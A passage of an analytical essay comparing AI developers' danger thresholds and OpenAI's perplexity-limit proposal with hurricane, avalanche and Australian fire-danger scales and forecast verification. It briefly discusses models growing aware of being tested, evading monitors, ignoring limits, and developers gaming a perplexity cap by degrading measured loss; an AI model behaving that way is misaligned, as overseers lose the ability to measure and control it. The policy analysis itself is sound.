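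The present arrangement has much the same effect without the overall score. Astra's cyber abilities alone led OpenAI to pause work and restrict functions, and weak abilities in biology could not have offset them. The frameworks also avoid one fault of the air quality index, because readers can see the finding for each danger. Developers can then match safeguards to each danger, which is necessary because a filter for questions about viruses does not stop a cyberattack.

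Separate thresholds work less well when abilities combine. Suppose an attack has three stages, such as finding a recipe, breaking into a supplier's ordering system and concealing the purchase. An unaided attacker has a 20% chance of success at each stage, and a model raises each chance to 40%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 0.8% to 6.4%. Doubling the chance at each stage might not cross any threshold, but it makes the whole attack eight times as likely to succeed. The same multiplication applies to any plan whose stages all have to work. Evaluators can catch this combined effect only if they test the whole plan or have a rule for results that come close to several thresholds at once.

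One such rule, based on the hurricane researchers' bonus step, would give a model just below High in two areas the scrutiny due to High. The avalanche matrix suggests another rule for dangers that come from the model itself. The model's skill at sabotage is like avalanche size, its tendency to ignore limits is like snowpack stability, and the number of copies working with little supervision is like frequency. A highly skilled model that reliably keeps to its limits may be less dangerous than a weaker one that doesn't. Filling in the matrix's cells would be much harder for AI than it was for snow, because avalanche forecasters had seen many winters of avalanches.

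The abilities of AI models also tend to rise together, because developers train one general model rather than a separate one for each task. It may therefore be possible to measure the general ability behind all the dangers instead of combining them.

### OpenAI's proposal: limits based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that can guess what comes next in a text needs less space to store that text. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

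Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator looks up the probability the model gave each token based on the words before it, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. If a model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2, the three values would be 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity would be 1.54. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is e raised to that power, here about 4.6. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time.

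The figures OpenAI released cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, describes the test text as a fixed set of material from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had held out of training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.8 gives it 45%. Over this seemingly small gain, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert cybersecurity work and results on open problems in mathematics.

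Most of the fall is recent. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the figures and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, where they would give the correct token a probability of about one half. Falling from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the recent pace, compared with four and a half years at the earlier pace.

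*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the essay's central paragraph, which explains what the measure is for. Pachocki reasons that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, so perplexity can serve as a warning of them even when nobody knows which test to run. The proposal would apply regardless of how much of the development work AI had taken over. Pachocki expects present methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve, and expects models to become more aware of being tested. Developers would therefore commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. The essay's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written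 reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Pachocki does not predict which abilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and accepts that developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki also concedes, with the words "and other measurements", that perplexity is not enough by itself. OpenAI admits that its set of test text is small, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Stanciuc notes that the proposal gives no first limit or starting date.

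Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, stated the idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

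Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but do not explain how to convert it into a distance from human ability. A log-perplexity of 0.70 measures how well a model predicts code, and people have no comparable score on the same text. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the post also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a comment in *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

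### Whose tokens, and which text?

Two developers can't directly compare their published figures, because their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to 130 over the whole passage. If the first model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second splits it into 170, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.76. A limit of 0.8 would stop only the second model.

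A simple fix for this problem is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim records that several OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard, but that they had not yet proposed a specific one. Developers would still have to agree on the adjustment, and each would know which version favoured its own models.

The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI can't give rivals its private code for a common test, and once a test text is public it may end up in training data. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that OpenAI's steep recent improvement might be partly an artefact, since the test consists of code and newer models train on more of it. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring open-weight models' perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended.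 The three sets of results correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the main finding. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's training mix and codebase remain private.

A low perplexity also doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the measure does not always favour the more accurate of two models. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6 each time, but on the tenth it gives the correct answer only 0.01. The second gets seven right at 0.6 and three wrong, giving the correct answer 0.4 on those three. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.92 and the second 0.63, so the less accurate model gets the better (lower) score because the first made one very confident mistake.

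### Gains made after pretraining

The more serious objection is that OpenAI's perplexity figures describe the model before reinforcement learning. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks such as writing working code. Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

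Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026) reports the figures below in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
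| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity could have allowed nearly all the progress made between those two releases.

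Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave in general, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. These models have downloadable files and are trained to work through problems step by step. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models as a group. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

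If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it carries over cleanly, and there is reason to think the slowdown would be smaller, because the developers in the sample were also free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move staff and computing power to the methods that remained open. OpenAI has also progressed much faster at constant loss, gaining 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in about eleven months. That gain came from the introduction of reasoning models, which may not be repeatable, and Ivanov's sample begins after it.

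The mismatch has recently reversed. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index has sped up to match. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers. They suggest that models differ in how well they work through problems in a long written answer, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves. If so, earlier models may have gained from that skill while loss was nearly flat, and later ones from better pretraining.

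Kaplan's remaining objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could make its measured loss worse without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could be as capable as any other model. A limit could also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

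Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. Faisal lists the others: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to verify the figures. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) similarly gives monitoring quality and AI's share of development work at least as much weight as model performance.

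### How the proposal compares with the hurricane scale

The hurricane scale supports part of Pachocki's case. Forecasters in different offices can measure wind in the same unit, and the public has understood the five categories for half a century. If developers agreed on a text and measured perplexity per character, they could also have a shared measure, one that is continuous and not capped at 100% as benchmark scores are. It could also reveal a sudden acceleration, as OpenAI's figures did, before anyone had designed a test for the abilities that followed.

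The record also shows that a low rating based on a single variable can be misleading. A Category 5 hurricane is always dangerous, but a Category 1 can still drown people. Kaplan describes loss in nearly the same terms, as giving "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Falling below a perplexity limit would be a sound reason for stricter safeguards, but staying above it would be little evidence that a model was safe. Perplexity is also less directly connected to harm than wind is. Wind knocks down houses, whereas predicting code well doesn't itself hurt anyone, and the link between perplexity and dangerous abilities has to be established separately for each new model.

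The Hurricane Center kept forecasting surge after removing it from its categories, and since 2017 the US National Weather Service has issued separate storm surge warnings. The equivalent for AI would be to add a perplexity limit to the existing biological, cyber and research thresholds and keep testing for each. Pachocki leaves room for this by referring to "other measurements", but does not name them or explain what should happen when their results conflict with perplexity. The hurricane record also can't show how well a limit would survive pressure from the companies it binds, because storms don't change their behavior to get a lower rating. A developer under a perplexity limit could move its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

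## Where the lines between levels are drawn

Agencies and companies have to decide where one level ends and the next begins, whatever they measure. Wind speed and fireline intensity rise smoothly, so the values alone don't show where "Extreme" starts. Some agencies set the boundary by how rarely a value occurs. Others set it where fires behave differently or do more damage, or by comparison with a past disaster. AI developers mostly define their thresholds by consequences, but they lack the loss records that fire researchers had.

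### Lines drawn by rarity

An agency can decide how often it wants to use a level, then find the index value that gives that frequency. Hollis, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for defining fire danger to support fire management operations*, give the example of an Extreme class meant to cover 3% of the days in a fire season. Its threshold is the 97th percentile of the index, the value that 97% of days stay below. Canada's provinces and territories set their classes this way.

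American agencies also use percentiles, but the percentiles differ by agency. The US Forest Service has customarily used the 90th and 97th, and the Bureau of Land Management the 80th and 95th. Suppose both agencies apply the same index to one weather station's records for 20 fire seasons of 150 days, or 3,000 days. The Forest Service's upper line would put 90 of those days in the top class, an average of 4.5 a year. The Bureau's would put 150 there, an average of 7.5 a year.

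The percentile method needs only weather records, so an agency can use it where nobody has counted burned houses. It also keeps the top level rare enough that people notice it and agencies can staff crews for it. But a damp district and a dry one get the same share of Extreme days, even if their fires burn differently. The fire researcher Martin Alexander objected that dangerous fires can therefore occur at moderate ratings, and proposed classes based on fire behaviour instead. And if an agency keeps recalculating its percentiles from recent seasons, 3% of days will be Extreme no matter how much the climate warms.

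### McArthur's classes and their replacements

The table compares McArthur's forest classes with the versions that followed in 2009 and 2022, with small differences in rounding removed.

| Index value | McArthur's classes (FFDI) | Classes from 2009 (FFDI) | Public rating since 2022 (Fire Behaviour Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | Low–Moderate | No rating |
| 6–11 | Moderate | Low–Moderate | No rating |
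| 12–23 | High | High | Moderate |
| 24–49 | Very High | Very High | High |
| 50–74 | Extreme | Severe | Extreme |
| 75–99 | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme |
| 100 and over | Above the scale | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The threshold numbers hardly changed, but their meaning did. An FFDI of 50 was what the formula produced for certain weather. For the new index, the designers first chose the fire conditions that should separate the categories, then assigned the familiar numbers to them. The category names also shifted, so 12 now marks the start of Moderate instead of High.

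### How the fire researchers chose the new lines

The designers looked for the points where firefighting tactics or likely losses change. They assumed at the start that two categories would be too few and eight too many. They then searched research papers and training manuals, consulted fire managers and scientists through workshops, surveys and practical exercises, and reanalysed 337 past fire runs. For forest, Hollis and colleagues arrived at five transition points, which are at 6, 12, 24, 50 and 100 on the published index scale.

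| Index | Fireline intensity | What changes in a forest fire | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 kW/m | The fire keeps burning by itself | Estimate from experimental burns and case studies |
| 12 | 750 kW/m | Conditions become unsuitable for most planned burns | A burning guide for silvertop ash forest |
| 24 | 4,000 kW/m | Crews move from attacking the fire to defending against it | Agency manuals and studies of firefighting |
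| 50 | 10,000 kW/m | House losses become likely | Past losses, and studies of aircraft and first attack |
| 100 | 30,000 kW/m | Large losses become increasingly likely | Past losses |

The researchers based the lower lines on firefighting tactics and the top two on losses, because tactics can't separate the levels once a fire is too fierce to attack. They had asked fire managers what they would do differently at an FFDI of 60 and at 100 or more. The managers described stronger public warnings, park closures, harvesting restrictions and earlier placement of crews. None described a difference in how the fire would behave or how they could fight it.

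The loss data clearly supported the line at 10,000 kilowatts per metre, since 97% of recorded house losses in forests had occurred above it. The top line was harder to place. The researchers fitted a model with one average percentage of houses lost below a chosen intensity and another above it, then moved the dividing line to find the best fit. The model fitted almost equally badly everywhere, with a typical error of 28.5 percentage points with the line at 30,000 and 27.5 at the best value, 55,000. An earlier analysis had suggested a change at 50,000, but the change appeared only with intensity plotted on a logarithmic scale.

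The Catastrophic rating starts at a fire intensity of 30,000, partly because 86% of forest house losses had occurred above that level. Fires above it destroyed an average of 38.9% of houses, compared with 15.9% for fires between 10,000 and 30,000. The difference is large, but intensity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in percentage losses between fires. The threshold is therefore a defensible choice within a wide range, and the data don't show a natural boundary there.

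In grassland, fire intensity and percentage loss were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Roughly three-quarters of house losses had occurred below 15,000 kilowatts per metre, the prototype's line for expected losses. The researchers described that line and the next one, at 25,000, as working estimates from expert opinion. The operational system later raised the lower line to 17,500. One reason intensity was a poor guide to losses is that wind can carry embers well ahead of a grassfire. Embers destroyed most of the 59 houses lost in two runs of the 1983 Cudgee fire in Victoria.

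The managers also disagreed about which variable should define the lines between levels. Some preferred the fire's speed and others its flame height. The designers chose fire intensity for most vegetation types because it related to both firefighting and losses, although it is hard to see or measure on a fireground.

### Four levels for the public

The designers of these categories did not intend them for public warnings. Separate research used surveys and small working groups to test what the public understood of the old ratings. *The Future of Forecasting Fire Danger* (Hollis and Mathews, 2022) reports that many Australians could recall seeing the roadside signs and forecasts, but many could not explain what fire danger was or remember ever doing anything because of a rating.

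The researchers drew four design principles from this: fewer levels, logical colours, simple English and messages about action. The public system merged the two lowest categories into "no rating" and gave each of the others an instruction. At Moderate, people should have a plan for a fire, and at High they should be prepared to carry it out. At Extreme they should start protecting themselves and their homes immediately, and at Catastrophic they should get out of any area where a bushfire could reach them, because staying could kill them.

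The surveys identified a real failure, because a warning sign is ineffective if people remember it but never act on it. They are weaker evidence that four is the right number of levels, because what people remember doing may differ from what they did, and a better message might have helped on the old six-level sign too. Professionals also interpreted the old scale inconsistently. According to Hollis and Mathews, some used McArthur's descriptions, some local versions, and others relied on their own experience or took the name of the rating literally.

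### Past disasters and open-ended top levels

McArthur used the Black Friday fires of 1939 to set the value of 100 on his scale. A disaster is a memorable benchmark, and setting one takes only a single event. But it fixes only one point on the scale, and serious harm can begin well below that point. Hollis and colleagues cite research on Australian bushfire deaths from 1901 to 2011, which found that fires killing five or more people had occurred on days when the early afternoon FFDI passed 50, half the benchmark value. Later disasters can also exceed the benchmark, as the 2003 and 2009 fires did, and the agency then has to decide whether to add another level.

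Hurricane researchers have had the same argument about Category 5, which starts at 157 miles per hour and has no upper limit. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale in a warming world* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) describes a hypothetical Category 6 starting at 192 miles per hour. Five storms had reached that speed by then, all since 2013. The strongest, Hurricane Patricia, had winds of 215 miles per hour off Mexico in 2015. Wind pressure rises with the square of speed, so a storm at 192 pushes on a wall about 50% harder than one at 157, and Patricia's peak winds would have pushed almost 90% harder.

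Wehner and Kossin argued that Category 5, which has no upper limit, hides this growing danger as the oceans warm. They wanted to draw attention to the risk and did not ask for a formal change to the scale. Jamie Rhome, deputy director of the National Hurricane Center, replied that Category 5 already means catastrophic wind damage, so the need for another level was unclear. The Center was also trying to shift public attention from categories to individual hazards such as surge and rain. Robert Simpson, the scale's co-author, had similarly argued in the 1990s that winds that strong would wreck buildings no matter how well they were engineered.

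Rhome has the better argument about public warnings. A family told to evacuate for a Category 5 hurricane would do the same for a Category 6, and an engineer who needs to distinguish the two can use the wind speed. Australia had a stronger case for adding a level in 2009 because the advice changed too. The new advice was that on the worst days even a well-prepared house might not be safe to defend.

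OpenAI's Critical level, like Category 5 for hurricanes, has no upper limit. GPT-6 Astra has reached it for cybersecurity, so a much more capable successor would get the same label. Forecasters can distinguish two Category 5 storms by reporting that one has winds of 160 miles per hour and the other 215. The Critical level isn't based on a measurement like wind speed, so OpenAI would have to describe the difference between the two models in words or with test scores that may already be close to 100%.

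### The AI thresholds, word by word

Help with chemical or biological weapons is the easiest danger to compare because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it. The table breaks down each company's lowest threshold for this danger. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's is the High threshold in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's is the first uplift level in version 3.0 of its framework, and that level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

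| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
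| For which task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known threat | Depends on the scenario |
| With what result | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | A known biological or chemical threat | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

In the first row, Anthropic and OpenAI describe people by their education and Google DeepMind describes them by their resources, so the descriptions don't cover the same people. A wealthy group without scientific training would fit OpenAI's description only if one of its members had a relevant technical background. A brilliant chemist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description.

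The thresholds also cover different tasks. A model that helps novices produce a dangerous agent but not release it effectively could meet OpenAI's threshold, which requires only creation, but not Anthropic's, which also requires deployment. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on how much extra harm the company predicted in its scenarios. The companies could therefore classify the model differently even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

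Anthropic has defined its higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, much more fully. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that "a small number" means, for example, hundreds, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons must be able to cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is the kind of disaster benchmark McArthur used. An evaluator still has to judge whether the model can "functionally substitute" for an expert, but has far fewer other terms to interpret.

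### How two evaluators could disagree

Evaluators who use the same framework can still disagree about what "significantly" means. In a hypothetical trial, 100 science graduates plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 100 others plan it without the model. Ten succeed with the model and five without it. One evaluator calls the help significant because it doubled the success rate. Another calls it minor because 90% of the people with the model still failed. A statistician might add that a difference of five people in groups this small could easily be chance. Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify which of these meanings applies.

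OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity raises a similar problem because it refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without defining "many" or "hardened" in that sentence. In expert trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. Judging by those trials alone, a strict evaluator would count two systems, which is not many, but a cautious one would reply that such software runs on many machines, so two successes put many systems at risk.

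When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it paraphrased the threshold loosely, writing of "many well-protected systems" and of a model working "without a person guiding each step". The threshold allows no human intervention, but the paraphrase would fit a model that occasionally needed a person's help. The paraphrase also left out the requirement that the flaws be of every severity. OpenAI may only have wanted plainer language for a public announcement, but an evaluator who applied the paraphrase would rate more models Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, so the definition may soon change.

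Numbers reduce this kind of disagreement but don't remove it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In February 2026 the policy described this as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out the phrase could mean twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. In the policy's current example, progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, and a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

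A later question was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it down by the same amount, keeping overall progress constant. In July, Anthropic decided that it would not, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Before that decision, two careful evaluators could have given opposite answers, even though the threshold already contained a number.

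Anthropic used to name specific tests in advance, which would have settled more of these disputes. It stopped in 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and because its best tests changed often. The company acknowledges that the resulting flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

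All these definitions describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes such capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Other industries already use such limits. Aviation regulators, for example, expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

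Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about a model's abilities mainly for the harm they could lead to. A stated limit on risk also lets a company treat different dangers consistently, and makes it harder to decide after seeing test results that the risk was acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

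A limit on acceptable harm could help set a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept at most one additional billion-dollar cyberattack per decade, or 0.1 a year. If 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points (0.1 ÷ 50) without exceeding that limit. The model's developer would then look for an ability that would raise the chance by about that much, such as completing a whole attack on a realistic test network, and make it the capability threshold.

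The calculation also shows why the authors don't want companies to rely on risk estimates alone. If the true number of groups is 500, the permitted increase falls to 0.02 points, and nobody knows the number of groups that accurately. Even a 0.2-point difference could take thousands of trial attacks to detect. The exercise is still useful because a company has to write down how many attackers it expects and how much harm it would accept. Outsiders can dispute those figures more easily than the word "significantly".

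The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly treated capability thresholds as the workable choice for now in a 2025 brief, because methods for estimating AI risk are immature. Google DeepMind's wording falls between capability and risk thresholds, because "additional expected harm" refers to risk, which its evaluators have to infer from a model's performance in chosen scenarios.

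### Setting a threshold before any disaster

AI developers can use parts of all three methods, even though they can't set their thresholds from past catastrophes. Rarity is the easiest to apply but the least informative. Each leading model tends to outperform nearly all earlier ones, so a 97th-percentile rule would put almost every new release in the top class. Comparison with earlier models is more useful for deciding when to reassess risk. Anthropic, for example, promises a new risk analysis for any public release significantly more capable than all the models it has already analysed.

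Disasters from other fields can indicate how much harm is intolerable, as COVID-19 does in Anthropic's policy, but not which abilities would let a model cause that much harm. McArthur could enter the weather on Black Friday into his scale, but there are no comparable test scores for an AI-assisted pandemic.

The middle of the Australian scale offers a better precedent. The line at 4,000 kilowatts per metre marks where direct attack on a forest fire usually stops working, which researchers could study on ordinary fires without waiting for a disaster. AI developers could similarly draw lines where a particular defence fails, such as where a model can evade its monitor or find flaws faster than software companies can repair them. This is an inference from the fire researchers' method, and they did not propose it themselves. Evaluators can test the first example in a controlled setting, and software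 companies can track the second from their repair times. Such a line would show when a developer was losing control of a danger, but not how much harm would follow, and it would move whenever the defence improved.

The fire researchers also published the basis for each threshold. Hollis and colleagues labelled nine of the prototype's 34 thresholds, which cover eight kinds of vegetation, as working estimates, so fire scientists know which ones most need better evidence. AI developers could do the same for terms such as "significantly", "many" and "hardened" by stating beside each threshold whether it came from a trial, a risk calculation or its writers' judgement.

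## How ratings are tested against events

Publishing the basis for a threshold lets other people criticise it, but checking whether the ratings turn out to be right is a harder test. It requires records of the ratings and of what happened afterwards. Australia's fire agencies collected both in the summer of 2017–18, and volcanologists have compared two decades of alerts with eruptions. AI developers have many test results but hardly any events to compare them with.

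### Hits, misses and false alarms

John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published one of the first comparisons of forecasts with events in 1884. He had forecast whether tornadoes would occur in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) combines his results for March to May 1884.

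| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The hit rate is the share of harmful events that had a warning, here 28 of 51, or 55%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by a harmful event, here 72 of 100, or 72%.

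Finley preferred a third figure, the share of all his forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6%. Critics soon pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. When an event is rare, the percentage of correct forecasts mostly reflects how often the event doesn't happen.

The hit rate has the opposite weakness, because a forecaster can raise it artificially by issuing more warnings, as Nurmi (2007) notes. Someone who predicted a tornado every time would have a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm ratio of 98%. Ebert and Milne recommend the Peirce skill score, also from 1884. It subtracts the share of non-events that had a warning (72 of 2,752) from the hit rate, which gives Finley 0.52. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always or never predicts a tornado scores 0. Finley had real skill, since 100 random warnings would have caught only about two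 tornadoes.

Rare events also provide very little data. With 51 tornadoes, the 95% confidence interval for Finley's hit rate runs from roughly 41% to 69%. If he had correctly forecast three of only five tornadoes, the interval would run from about 15% to 95%, too wide to be of much use in judging his skill.

Even a very good forecaster of rare events will issue mostly false alarms. Suppose a disaster happens on one day in 1,000, and a forecaster warns of 90% of those days and wrongly warns on only 1% of the others. Over 10,000 days there would be 10 disasters, nine of them with a warning, and about 100 false alarms. The false alarm ratio would be 92%. Forecasts of moderate and extreme events are also difficult to compare, because the hit rate usually shrinks towards zero as researchers narrow the definition to rarer events, according to *Extremal Dependence Indices*.

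Fire danger ratings are hard to test against events because they describe how a fire would behave if one started. *Variability and drivers of extreme fire weather in fire-prone areas* found that many major fires in south-eastern Australia had occurred on the days with the highest values of McArthur's Forest Fire Danger Index, but that some of those days had no known major fire. The ratings on those days may still have been correct if no fire started.

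### The Australian live trial

The developers of the AFDRS got around this problem by comparing forecasts with actual fires. Grootemaat, Matthews and colleagues (2024) report the trial in *Live trial performance of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*. It ran from October 2017 to March 2018 and used the research prototype. Fire and land agencies nominated 71 experts to take part. For each wildfire or planned burn, a participant recorded the fire's size and behaviour, how crews fought it and what it threatened. The participant then chose the category that best described it, from 1, for fires that mostly go out by themselves, to 6, for fires that grow rapidly and will probably destroy lives and property. Participants also rated each fire on McArthur's scale.

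The trial produced 264 observations. Few fires in one season reach the top categories, so the researchers added 72 observations from about 20 major fires outside the trial period. The combined 336 observations cover fewer than 336 fires, because a single fire could contribute up to ten observations from different stages.

The table compares the forecasts with the experts' ratings. "Too high" means the forecast was at least one category above the expert's rating.

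| Vegetation model | Observations | AFDRS correct | McArthur correct | AFDRS too high / too low | McArthur too high / too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 187 | 54% | 46% | 36% / 10% | 19% / 35% |
| Grassland | 77 | 53% | 39% | 39% / 8% | 5% / 56% |
| Northern grassland | 18 | 78% | 50% | 11% / 11% | 11% / 39% |
| Shrubland | 18 | 61% | 17% | 22% / 17% | 6% / 78% |
| Mallee-heath | 15 | 40% | 47% | 53% / 7% | 33% / 20% |
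| Spinifex | 10 | 80% | 50% | 20% / 0% | 50% / 0% |
| Buttongrass | 6 | 67% | 50% | 33% / 0% | 0% / 50% |
| Pine | 5 | 40% | 20% | 60% / 0% | 0% / 80% |
| All | 336 | 56% | 43% | 35% / 9% | 16% / 41% |

The new system was better overall, though it matched the experts in only 56% of observations. Forecasting Category 2 every time would have matched them in 28%. The biggest improvement was in shrubland, which McArthur's formulas were never designed for. There was also an improvement in forest, which McArthur's index was built for, partly because the new system allows for local differences in the amount of fuel. The new system did worse in mallee-heath, but only by one observation out of 15.

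The two systems tended to err in opposite directions. McArthur's underrated 41% of observations, while the AFDRS underrated only 9% but overrated 35%. Any system can reduce its underestimates by rating everything higher, so fewer underestimates alone would be little evidence of a better system. But the AFDRS also got more ratings exactly right, and its multi-category Peirce skill score was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for McArthur's.

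The evidence is weakest for Category 6, the highest level. Experts put only 14 of the 336 observations in it, compared with 259 in Categories 2 to 4, and only one of the 14 came from the season itself rather than the added fires. On the added fires, the AFDRS was right 61% of the time and McArthur's system 33%. But on the Gerrity score, which gives extra credit for getting rare categories right and penalises large errors more than small ones, McArthur's system was slightly ahead on those fires, by 0.48 to 0.46. Without the added fires, the AFDRS was right about 55% of the time and McArthur's system 46%, a smaller lead than in the full set.

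### Experts as the standard

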